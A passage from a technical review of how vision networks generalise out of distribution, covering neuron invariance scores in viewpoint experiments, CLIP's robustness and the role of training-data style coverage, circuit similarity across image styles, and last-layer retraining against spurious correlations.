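| Responses to its preferred car | 0.9, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Average response to that car (â) | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Average response to other cars (ā) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Selectivity | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Invariance | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Specialisation | 0.79 | 0.40 |

Neuron B is more selective than neuron A, since it hardly responds to other cars. But it detects its own car from only two of the five angles, so a classifier that relied on it would miss the car from the other three. Neuron A is a little less selective but far more useful for recognising the car from any angle.

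The median specialisation score in the last convolutional layer rose as training covered more cells, and it was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. OOD accuracy followed the same pattern. On Biased-Cars, the networks differed much more in invariance than in selectivity.

### Held-out views inside the score

Madan and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Another problem is that the score appears to use responses to the same combinations of category and viewpoint as the OOD test. Its grid covers all combinations, and the detailed description of the rescaling does not exclude the held-out ones.

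One held-out view can greatly change a neuron's invariance score, because the score depends only on the highest and lowest responses. Suppose a neuron responds with 0.9 to four trained views of its preferred car, with 0.1 to the held-out view, and with 0.15 on average to other cars. Its invariance is 1 and its specialisation 0.85 when calculated from the trained views alone, but they drop to 0.2 and 0.36 when the held-out view is included. If the output layer relies on neurons like this one, the network will also misclassify the held-out view, so the low score and the low OOD accuracy will both reflect the same failure.

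The correlation is still informative about how the networks succeed. A network could have recognised cars from new angles by combining several neurons like B, each responsible for a few views, which would have given it high OOD accuracy with low specialisation. But a score that includes the held-out views cannot predict OOD accuracy in advance. Computing the score from only the trained cells would solve this, but the gap between highest and lowest response tends to widen as the number of views grows, which would count against the networks trained on more cells.

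One control experiment comes closer to showing a cause. For digits in nine positions, Madan and colleagues removed the pooling step near the end of the network, which merges a feature's responses from different parts of the image. Accuracy at naming digits in held-out positions dropped to baseline, so built-in invariance to position clearly mattered. But no comparably simple operation makes a network ignore the rotation of a solid object.

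### Increasing invariance directly

Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, tried to raise invariance through training. They added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

λ × ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Here x and x′ are two training images of the same category, g gives the activations of 512 neurons near the output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the neurons respond similarly to both images, even if the angle or lighting differs. The classification loss keeps different categories apart. The method uses only existing training images, so it does not change the coverage of the data.

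The experiment covered 12 cases, with four datasets at three levels of variety. OOD accuracy was higher with the penalty than with ordinary training in 11 of them. A version of the specialisation score rose in 10 cases, and accuracy rose in all 10. This supports the structure account better than a matching trend would, because the internal property changed while the data stayed the same.

Sakai and colleagues also tried two changes that do not target invariance. They trained networks for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, and adjusted a setting of batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

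| | OOD accuracy rose | Score rose | Accuracy rose where score rose | Accuracy rose where score did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance penalty | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Longer training | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Adjusted normalisation | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| All | 29 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 23 of 26 | 6 of 10 |

Over all the networks, the correlation between the score and OOD accuracy was 0.89. However, accuracy also rose in 6 of the 10 cases where the score did not. Sakai and colleagues conclude that there may be another mechanism, or that the score misses some of the relevant invariance. The difference between 23 of 26 and 6 of 10 could also be due to chance. If all 36 cases were independent, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The researchers also write that increases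 in the score precede increases in accuracy, but these counts compare finished networks and cannot show which came first.

Longer training gave the largest single improvement, 22.2 percentage points. OOD accuracy often kept rising slowly long after ID accuracy had levelled off.

The tuning may have favoured the penalty. Sakai and colleagues chose each method's settings by its OOD accuracy in a separate trial, which requires labelled examples of the shift, as in the dispute over invariant risk minimisation. They tuned only the learning rate for ordinary training, but for the penalty they also tuned its strength and how often to change the image pairs. The penalty also suppresses every difference within a category, including a car's colour and surroundings, so the improvement may not come from invariance to viewpoint. Combining all three changes did worse than ordinary training in 7 of the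 12 cases. If all three work by making neurons more specialised, as the researchers suggest, they evidently interfere with one another during training.

### Learning a transformation from other objects

In the grid experiments, every category lacks at least one viewpoint. Another design trains the network on some categories under every condition and on others under only a few, to test whether the first group helps it recognise the second under the missing conditions. *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (Zaidi, Boix and colleagues, 2020) used this design with 12 transformations, including blur, noise and rotation. One dataset contained the faces of 388 people. The network trained on both ordinary and transformed photographs of some people but only ordinary photographs of the rest, then had to recognise the second group in transformed photographs.

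When only a few people appeared transformed during training, the network recognised transformed photographs of them almost perfectly by using the transformation itself as a shortcut. It mostly mistook transformed photographs of anyone else for one of those few people. As more people appeared transformed, the shortcut became less useful, accuracy on the remaining people improved, and neurons in the second-to-last layer became more invariant.

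These results are more informative than the grid experiments for two reasons. First, networks could reach high accuracy on the people who had appeared transformed without invariant neurons, so invariance mattered only for extending the ability to others. Second, invariance was nearly the same for both groups, except when very few people appeared transformed. A researcher could therefore measure invariance on the first group, using only ID images, and avoid the circularity in the specialisation score.

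Zaidi and colleagues also silenced the 80 to 90% of neurons that responded weakly to each image, and accuracy fell by less than 1% overall. Silencing the strongly responding neurons instead reduced accuracy to a very low level. This confirms that the network uses the neurons they measured. It does not show that invariant neurons matter more than the others, because they silenced all the active neurons together.

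Rotation by 90 or 180 degrees was the hardest transformation to extend to new categories, with improvements of only a few percent. Rotation moves the parts of an object to new places, whereas blur alters each small patch of an image in place. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that networks of this kind have difficulty relating parts that are far apart.

Theory gives another reason to expect difficulty. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) analyses the same design, using the example of a child who handles toys in every pose but sees heavy furniture in only a few. It treats networks as infinitely wide, which makes them equivalent to kernel machines, classifiers that compare each new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. It finds that such networks are "a priori unable to leverage data symmetries for generalization". Real networks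 have finite width and adjust their internal features during training, so they may do better than the theory implies.

### Which rotations carry over

*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to rotation in three dimensions. A network has to identify 50 individual objects, such as 50 aeroplanes. Between 10 and 40 of them are "fully seen", meaning that they appear in training from every angle. The others are "partly seen", and might turn through a full circle about one axis but only about 6 degrees either way about the second and 14 about the third. The training set always has 4,000 images of each object. The researchers also used cars and irregular shapes built from blocks, which lack the symmetry of vehicles.

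Cooper and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each small range of orientations, because averages can hide where a network succeeds. As the number of fully seen objects increased, accuracy on new orientations of the partly seen ones rose, but mainly for in-plane rotations of familiar views. An in-plane rotation is one that turning the photograph could produce, as when an aeroplane seen from above points left instead of up. Accuracy remained at or below chance for rotations that bring other surfaces into view, except for small ones and some that preserve the object's outline. The pattern was the same in two convolutional networks, a transformer and a network with recurrent connections modelled on the brain. Pretraining on ImageNet did not meaningfully change it.

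Cooper and colleagues then built a model to predict accuracy at each orientation from the orientations in training. It has three parts.

- **Small angles.** A = 1 − φ/180°, where φ is the angle of rotation from the nearest familiar orientation.
- **In-plane rotation.** E = |c · e|, where c is the direction of the camera and e is the axis of rotation from a familiar orientation, both of length 1. E is 1 when the object turns about the line of sight and 0 when it turns about an axis at right angles to it. The model uses the highest value over all familiar orientations.
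- **Silhouette.** The model calculates A and E again after turning every familiar orientation by 180 degrees to one with a similar outline. An aeroplane has much the same outline from below as from above.

Suppose the only familiar view of a car is from the front. If the car is upside down but still faces the camera, A is 0 and E is 1. If the car is upright and seen from the side, A is 0.5 and E is 0. The side view is closer in angle to the familiar view, but networks learn to handle cases like the upside-down car.

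Each of the four values passes through an S-shaped function with three adjustable parameters, and the results are added to predict accuracy. With 40 fully seen objects, predicted and measured accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 in every condition. The small-angle part was the best single predictor for the block shapes and the in-plane part was the best for the vehicles, while the silhouette part made little difference overall. With more fully seen objects, the in-plane part predicted accuracy better and the small-angle part predicted it less well.

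The 12 parameters are chosen to maximise the correlation with the measured accuracies, so a high correlation shows a good fit more than a successful forecast. Correlation also does not measure the overall level of accuracy, so a network could match the predicted pattern closely while making many mistakes.

The model uses only the training orientations and some geometry, and nothing from inside the network. By the standard applied to Chang and colleagues' boundary, its success therefore supports the coverage explanation at least as much as the structural one. But the upside-down car shows that coverage here must mean more than nearness to a training view. The network also recognises the partly seen objects from more angles when 40 other objects are fully seen than when 10 are, even though the partly seen objects have the same training views in both cases. What the training data cover seems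 to depend partly on what the network has learned from other objects. This fits the account in which varied data work by producing the right internal structure.

The result of Cooper and colleagues seems to conflict with that of Zaidi and colleagues, who found that rotation hardly carried over, although their rotations were in-plane. Zaidi and colleagues trained their networks on one fixed angle at a time, whereas the fully seen objects in Cooper and colleagues' study appeared at every angle in between. The images, objects and networks also differed, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. Cooper and colleagues' success is also incomplete, since the orientations they class as generalisable include some where accuracy is only just above chance.

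When the researchers added random in-plane rotations to the training images of all objects, accuracy at the generalisable orientations became high. This remedy is easy, but rotating a flat image cannot reveal the far side of an object. Larger models still have trouble with new viewpoints. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared large pretrained vision models across a range of differences in viewing angle. CLIP and three generations of DINO, a model trained on unlabelled images, did best, but performance still declined as the difference grew. It fell most for beds, sinks, coat racks and guitar stands.

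### How invariance might spread between objects

Cooper and colleagues propose that invariance spreads from fully seen to partly seen objects through features they share. Suppose a neuron detects tail fins. Training on the fully seen aeroplanes makes it respond to a tail fin at many orientations. A partly seen aeroplane has a similar fin, so the neuron also responds to that aeroplane at orientations in which it never appeared during training.

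To test this, they compare a neuron's average response to an object at the familiar orientations, r₁, with its average response at a set of new ones, r₂:

invariance = 1 − |r₂ − r₁| / (r₂ + r₁)

Responses of 0.8 and 0.6 give an invariance score of 0.86. The researchers average the score over neurons and objects, separately for the generalisable new orientations and the other new orientations. For partly seen objects, invariance was higher at the generalisable orientations and rose with accuracy.

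On its own, this measure has the same weakness as the specialisation score. It uses responses to OOD images, and the researchers divided the orientations with a model fitted to OOD accuracy. The average also includes only neurons that respond strongly in both sets of orientations. A neuron that stops responding at a new angle is excluded rather than lowering the score, so the measure may understate how much invariance is lost.

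The fully seen objects provide better evidence. Networks identified them almost perfectly at every orientation, yet the networks' neurons were more invariant across in-plane rotations of these objects than across other rotations. In most experiments, the invariance scores for fully and partly seen objects differed by no more than about 0.1. Invariance measured on fully seen objects thus indicates which new orientations of other objects the network will recognise. Accuracy on the fully seen objects could not indicate this because it was nearly perfect at every orientation.

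The comparison still does not establish that shared features transfer the invariance from fully seen objects to partly seen ones, because adding fully seen objects could improve the network in several ways at once. Accuracy at new orientations also rose when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the partly seen ones were block shapes, which have no tail fins or wings. If shared features explain that result too, they must be simpler ones, such as edges and corners. Cooper and colleagues suspect that invariance stops at in-plane rotations because other rotations hide some parts of an object behind others, leaving a feature detector nothing to respond to.

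Cooper and colleagues report only correlations between invariance and accuracy. Ablation could test the proposal more directly. If the proposal is right, silencing the most invariant neurons should reduce accuracy on partly seen objects more at in-plane rotations than at familiar orientations, where neurons tied to particular views could still identify the objects. The earlier work does not provide fully independent support, since Xavier Boix is an author of all four studies of single neurons and their measures are closely related.

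## Image and text models: varied training data or shared internal features

In the viewpoint experiments, the researchers chose the training images and knew which views of each object were missing. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, and much of the dispute about its robustness concerns what those images show.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into vectors called embeddings. It trains on batches of captioned images with a contrastive loss, which is low when each image's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, a researcher writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel", and picks the class whose caption embedding is closest to the photograph's. CLIP can therefore classify images into ImageNet's classes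 without any training on ImageNet.

### Robustness beyond what ID accuracy predicts

More accurate models usually do better after a shift too, so high OOD accuracy may only mean that a model is good in general. Effective robustness corrects for this. Fang and colleagues, who adopted the measure from earlier work, define it as

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

where β is a curve fitted to models trained on ImageNet. It gives the OOD accuracy that is typical of such models at each level of ID accuracy. Suppose that ImageNet models scoring 80% on ordinary photographs typically score 35% on sketches, and those scoring 70% typically score 25%. A model that scores 80% and 37% has an effective robustness of 2 points. One that scores 70% and 36% has an effective robustness of 11 points, although it recognises slightly fewer sketches.

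Effective robustness can be misleading when models differ widely in ID accuracy. If the 70% model guessed at random on half of all images, its accuracy would fall to about 35% ID and 18% on sketches. ImageNet models with 35% ID accuracy might typically score only 4% on sketches, so the model's effective robustness would rise to 14 points even though it had become less accurate on both.

### What Fang and colleagues ruled out

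CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the size of its training set, the source of its images, its use of captions in training and testing, and its loss function. Size was the easiest to rule out as the cause of its robustness, because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of the data lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one set of models on the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both sets of models followed roughly the same curve. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. However, the best model trained on the captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet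 and 2.7% on sketches, and a difference in robustness would be hard to detect at such low accuracy.

A second experiment removed most of the language from a dataset that does make CLIP robust, a collection of 15 million Flickr images. The researchers trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the OOD sets. CLIP trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so nearly all the robustness was available without a language model.

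The wording of the captions used in testing didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. In over a hundred variations, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, much as in the guessing example. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet produced little or no effective robustness. The remaining candidate was the source of the images, and replacing ImageNet with the Flickr collection did change effective robustness. This is good evidence that the data matter, but the two collections of web images differ in too many ways to show which property is responsible.

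### Removing near-copies and removing a style

An obvious possible explanation for CLIP's generalisation is that it had already trained on images very similar to the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. They measured how similar two images were by the angle between their embeddings in a trained CLIP model. Accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate there.

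"Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?" shows that near-copies of test images in the training data explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models. For each test image, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar, so that the web data contained nothing closer to the test than ImageNet did. For the sketch test, this meant deleting 8.3 million of 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on sketches, compared with 50.2% before the deletion. It scored 68.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet models at that level would score about 14% on sketches, so CLIP's effective robustness, the difference between the two sketch scores, was still about 31 points.

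However, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, estimates that at least 11 million renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images) remained in the training data after the sketches closest to the test images were deleted. The researchers labelled thousands of images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and kept 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They also removed photographs from the rendition tests.

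A CLIP model trained on these photographs scored 17.8% on renditions. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with the same number of renditions raised the score to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed (39.7% and 39.0%). On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs were around 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on a random sample of LAION of the same size. This ratio stayed much the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

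These results suggest that coverage of a style matters far more than coverage of particular images. However, the model trained only on photographs was as robust on unusual photographs as one trained on all of LAION. Adding photographs to the training data also greatly reduced the number of renditions needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so something the model learned from photographs must carry over. Neither study shows whether sketches in the training data help only with the classes they depict, because the mixtures contained renditions of all kinds of things.

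### Sketches of classes known from other styles

To find out, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled both the styles and the classes in the training data. They used DomainNet, a dataset in which 345 classes appear as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. They set aside 15 classes for testing, including lion, penguin, pizza and saxophone. With sketches as the test style, the four main training mixtures were:

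- photographs of all classes;
- photographs and the four other styles, again of all classes, but no sketches;
- photographs of all classes and sketches of the 330 classes not set aside;
- photographs and the four other styles of all classes, plus sketches of the 330 classes.

The photographs included a large captioned set based on ImageNet. In every test, CLIP classified sketches of the same 15 classes, choosing among all 345 classes. The researchers kept the training sets at similar sizes, so a mixture with more styles had fewer images in each style. Three further mixtures changed which sketches the training data included.

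| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Sketches of the 330 classes | 19.2% |
| Four other styles and sketches of the 330 classes | 28.1% |
| Sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches of all 345 classes | 44.3% |

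Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, although the model had never trained on a sketch. Surprisingly, adding sketches of the 330 classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP was using a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of the 330 classes, CLIP can learn that sketches always belong to those classes, but none of the test images do. Zaidi and colleagues had found the same kind of error with transformed photographs of faces.

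They therefore replaced these sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy reached 36.9%. Part of this improvement may come from the scoring, because a model that still associates sketches with the classes it has seen as sketches can no longer choose those classes. But accuracy was also well above the 30.1% reached without any sketches, so sketches of other things did help the model recognise a sketched lion. This mixture improved on training with photographs alone by about 70% as much as including sketches of the test classes did.

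Kempf and colleagues suggest that this result may explain why CLIP did so well after Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the near-copies. The reduced dataset still had sketches of many other things and pictures of the test classes in other styles, much like the best of these mixtures. The explanation is tentative because the web data could differ from the mixtures in other ways.

Variety did not help equally with every test style.

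| Test style | Photographs only | Other styles added | Test style added for 330 classes | Test style added for all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
| Doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 51.5% |

(The last two columns also include the other styles.) Accuracy improved substantially only on clip art and sketches, and adding either of these styles to the training data helped the other more than adding any other style did. Adding infographics or doodles improved accuracy on sketches only a little or slightly reduced it. The coverage account predicts this if coverage means having similar styles in the training data, and the result counts against the simple rule that more styles are better. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures showed a similar pattern,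 with accuracy on sketches rising from 15.0% to 27.4% when the other styles were added. Variety could therefore make a model more robust without captions, as Fang and colleagues had found.

### How variety could produce shared structure

Experiments by Uselis and colleagues on colours and shapes suggest how training on pictures in one style could help a model with pictures in another. Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations are sums of vectors, and those vectors are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier needs to be trained on only two combinations for each concept value to classify all the others correctly.

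Suppose a network represents a photograph of a lion as (2, 0, 0), a photograph of a penguin as (0, 2, 0) and a sketch of a lion as (2, 0, 3). Changing from photograph to sketch adds (0, 0, 3), so a sketch of a penguin should be (0, 2, 3). A classifier that compares the first two numbers will recognise it, even if the training data contained no penguin sketches. If the network instead uses separate numbers for sketches, a lion sketch might be (0, 0, 0, 5, 1), and the two photographs and the lion sketch would not indicate what numbers a penguin sketch should have.

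Uselis and colleagues also estimated the concept vectors in CLIP and other pretrained models from two combinations per value, then used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept in every dataset. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2, which learns without captions, did best on shapes, but no model was accurate on everything.

Kempf and colleagues looked for shared features in their own models with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each embedding from only a few of 4,096 learned features. For each test class, they listed the 5 to 20 most important features in each style and counted how many appeared in both of two styles. Training on more styles, rather than on photographs alone, raised this overlap by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 3 to 4 for sketches. The models in this analysis used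 a larger base set of captioned web images, because the autoencoder had found poor features in their main models. Overlap and accuracy rose together, but this does not show that one caused the other.

### Why CLIP failed on unseen doodles

The contrast was much clearer for doodles. When the training data included all the other styles and doodles of 330 classes, CLIP classified doodles of those classes with 50.7% accuracy. On doodles of the remaining 15 classes, its accuracy was 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among all 345 classes. The model had learned to recognise doodles and had trained on the 15 classes in every other style, but it could rarely combine the two.

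Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions kept CLIP from relating doodles to photographs of the same things. Half of the DomainNet captions named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", so CLIP might have lowered its loss by placing doodles near captions that mention doodles. The doodle embeddings also formed a cluster far from those of all other images. The researchers retrained the model with captions that never named the style, such as "an image of a lion". The doodle embeddings then overlapped with those of other images, but accuracy was 0.7% on unseen classes and fell to 46.2% on seen classes.

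They concluded that similar final embeddings are not enough if the network reaches them by separate routes. This conclusion needs qualifying, because CLIP's classification depends only on the final embedding and the captions. If doodles of lions had the same embeddings as photographs of lions, the model would have classified them about as well. Removing the style from the captions must therefore have brought doodles as a group closer to other images, without bringing doodles of each unseen class close to other images of that class. The experiment shows that mixing the styles together in the last layer is not sufficient.

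To examine the earlier layers, the researchers identified a circuit for each class in each style. They measured a neuron's effect on the class score as

effect = score with the neuron set to 0 − score with the neuron unchanged

If setting a neuron to zero lowers the score for "lion" from 8 to 5, its effect is −3. Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so they estimated the effects from the slope of the score at ten points between zero and the neuron's actual activation. They kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer. For each of these, they used the same method to find the three neurons in earlier layers that affected it most. The neurons and the connections between them form the circuit.

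They compared circuits for the same class in different styles using two measures. The Jaccard index is the number of neurons that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 neurons with 40 in common score 40/160, or 0.25. The Weisfeiler–Lehman similarity also takes connections into account. It repeatedly relabels each neuron by combining its label with those of its neighbours, then counts the labels that the two circuits have in common. After one round, a neuron matches only if its immediate connections also match, and after three rounds the wiring must match up to three steps away. The score is scaled so that identical circuits score 1.

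In the model trained on captions without style names, doodle circuits had an average similarity of 0.218 to those of other styles, compared with an average of 0.268 for the other styles. Doodles also shared the fewest neurons with other styles and had the least similar activations in intermediate layers. Kempf and colleagues infer that generalisation requires "sufficient sharing of intermediate features and circuitry".

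### How much the doodle result can support

The explanation fits the failure well, because a separate doodle circuit could work for the 330 classes it was trained on and still fail on a doodle of a penguin. But this comparison comes from one model, in which doodles were the only style with classes missing from training and the only style on which generalisation almost completely failed. With only one failing style, anything unusual about doodles will appear to explain the failure.

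Doodles consist of a few rough lines, so they look different from other images. That difference may explain both why they activate different neurons and why models generalise badly to them, without the separate circuits causing the failure. Kempf and colleagues partly accept this, since they attribute the lack of shared circuits to a lack of shared features in the images.

Within the doodles, the similarity score was also nearly the same for seen and unseen classes, at 0.218 and 0.211, although accuracy was 46.2% for the seen classes and 0.7% for the unseen ones. This is consistent with a separate circuit that works only for the classes it was trained on, but low similarity therefore does not by itself indicate poor accuracy. Infographics had the second lowest similarity, at 0.246, and the other four styles scored between 0.266 and 0.281. The word "sufficient" does not specify how much similarity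 a model needs.

The method used to find circuits affects how similar they appear. *Certified Circuits* (2026) compares circuits found on ImageNet with those found on shifted images of the same classes. Overlap was generally higher with a method that leaves out neurons whose role is unstable than with standard methods. A difference such as 0.218 against 0.268 is therefore meaningful only between circuits found by the same method, and another method might make it larger or smaller.

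### Circuit similarity in 48 classifiers

A larger study avoids the dependence on one failing style. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared 48 classifiers, combining four network designs, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. In the main experiment, the classifiers trained on three of the four styles in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and then had to classify the fourth. The researchers extracted a circuit for each class in each training style and calculated

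alignment = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

where each comparison is between two styles. Suppose that lion circuits in photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.6, penguin circuits have 0.5, and the two comparisons between lions and penguins give 0.2 and 0.3. The alignment is 0.55 − 0.25, or 0.30. A network with a similarity of 0.8 within classes and 0.7 between them would score only 0.10. Its circuits hardly change with style, but they hardly change with class either, which is the same problem as invariance without selectivity. The similarity reported by Kempf and colleagues has no such correction.

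The classifiers' ranking by alignment had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on the left-out style. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images from the training styles, and 0.58 for a common measure that compares activations instead of circuits. On DomainNet, the correlation for alignment was 0.79. The alignment calculation uses no images from the new style, so it is a real prediction. The classifiers were also trained on the same styles, so differences in coverage are unlikely to explain why some did better than others. For both reasons, this is better evidence for the structure account than the doodles are.

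The link between alignment and OOD accuracy is still a correlation. Banerjee and colleagues prove that averaging over more styles makes the ranking of classifiers by alignment more reliable. If two classifiers' true alignment differs by m, and the difference has a standard deviation of σ across styles, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order after M styles is at most σ²/(M × m²). With σ and m both at 0.1 and the three training styles in PACS, this bound is one third. The bound applies only to the ranking by alignment. To connect it to accuracy, they assume that a classifier with higher OOD accuracy always has higher alignment. They prove only that a classifier with perfect OOD accuracy must have circuits that stay the same across styles and differ between classes, and they rely on experiments for classifiers with imperfect OOD accuracy.

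Classifiers trained with invariant risk minimisation had high alignment and high accuracy, while those trained ordinarily had low values of both. This accuracy advantage conflicts with the DomainBed comparison, which had found none. Alignment might partly reflect the training method, but that cannot fully explain the result, because alignment and accuracy had a correlation of at least 0.89 even among classifiers trained with the same method.

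In another experiment relevant to the doodles, they used an image generator to make a series of datasets that changed gradually from paintings to photographs. They trained networks on each dataset and compared the circuits with those for paintings. In all four network designs, circuit similarity fell steadily as the images became more photographic. Circuit similarity is thus partly a measure of how different two sets of images look, and under the coverage account that difference would also predict failure.

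### Changing the structure while keeping the data

To separate the effect of shared features from that of varied training data, an intervention would have to make a network's circuits more or less similar across styles without changing its training images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports an experiment close to this. One established method trains a second classifier to identify an image's style from the network's representation, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. This method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when applied to the whole of CLIP's image encoder. A version that encouraged the encoders to retain information about style, and removed it only at the decision layer, was more robust on the most unusual datasets.

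This result is evidence against the idea that more invariance throughout a network is always better, but it does not test the explanation for the doodles. Removing information about style does not ensure that lions in two styles activate the same neurons. The researchers also suspect that removing this information from every layer destroyed useful features from CLIP's original training.

A more direct test would keep the images and captions of the mixture that failed on doodles, but add a training penalty that makes neurons in the intermediate layers respond similarly to a doodle and a photograph of the same class. The penalty would use only the 330 classes that appear as doodles. Sakai and colleagues used a similar penalty for objects seen from different angles. A control model would be trained with an equally strong penalty that matches doodles to photographs on average, regardless of class.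 If accuracy on the 15 unseen classes rose well above 1.7% with the first penalty and stayed low with the second, shared features would be a cause of generalisation and not just a sign of it.

Ablation could test the same claim in a model that succeeds. In the model trained on the mixture that reached 36.9% on sketches, researchers could silence the neurons shared by the circuits for sketches and photographs, and compare the effect with silencing the same number of neurons that matter only for sketches. If the model uses the shared neurons to recognise unseen classes, silencing them should reduce accuracy more on sketches of the 15 test classes than on sketches of classes it was trained on.

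The opposite intervention would test whether varied data can help without shared circuits. Researchers could train a network on every style, with a penalty that keeps the circuits for different styles separate. If it still recognised sketches of unseen classes as well as a network trained without the penalty, the benefit of varied data would not depend on shared circuits.

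## Reusing image features on new tasks: when invariance goes too far

Retraining only a network's output layer can show whether the earlier layers hold useful features that the old output layer did not use. It also lets the network sort images into new classes, but the earlier layers may have discarded information needed to tell those classes apart.

### Birds on the wrong background

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographed birds onto photographs of other places. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, with land behind landbirds and water behind waterbirds. The two matching groups contain 3,498 and 1,057 images, while the two mismatched groups contain only 184 and 56.

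An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 98.1%, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, but only 74.9% on its worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced its output layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. The average fell to 94.2%, presumably because the new layer relied less on the background, which usually matches the correct label.

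In another experiment they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Without retraining, a network trained on the usual mixture scored 93.7% on the worse of the two bird types. A network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 94.0%, although its worst-group accuracy on the original images was 38.4%. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored only slightly higher, at 94.7%, so the background shortcut had not stopped the other two from learning features of the birds. All these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain some of those features. However, on simpler images the researchers found similar results without pretraining. The main exception was a set of images that paired a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always predicted the label, a new output layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks.

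These results suggest that the output layer caused most of the failure. But the new output layer was trained on labelled examples of the rare combinations, which gave it coverage that the original data lacked. The benefit was also much smaller when the shift was not limited to one known shortcut. Retraining a ResNet-50's output layer on ImageNet photographs and copies with altered textures raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 27.2% on artistic renditions and from 39.8% to 40.7% on corrupted images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that the retrained classifiers could still rely on shortcuts.

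### Reading from earlier layers

Retraining the output layer makes sense only if the layer just before it has the best features. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested whether it does by training a linear classifier on each layer of frozen networks, using only the original training data. They compared worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on two versions of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. In the first, the task is to identify blond hair, and blond men are rare. The second, MultiCelebA, has several shortcuts.

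| | Layer before the output | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

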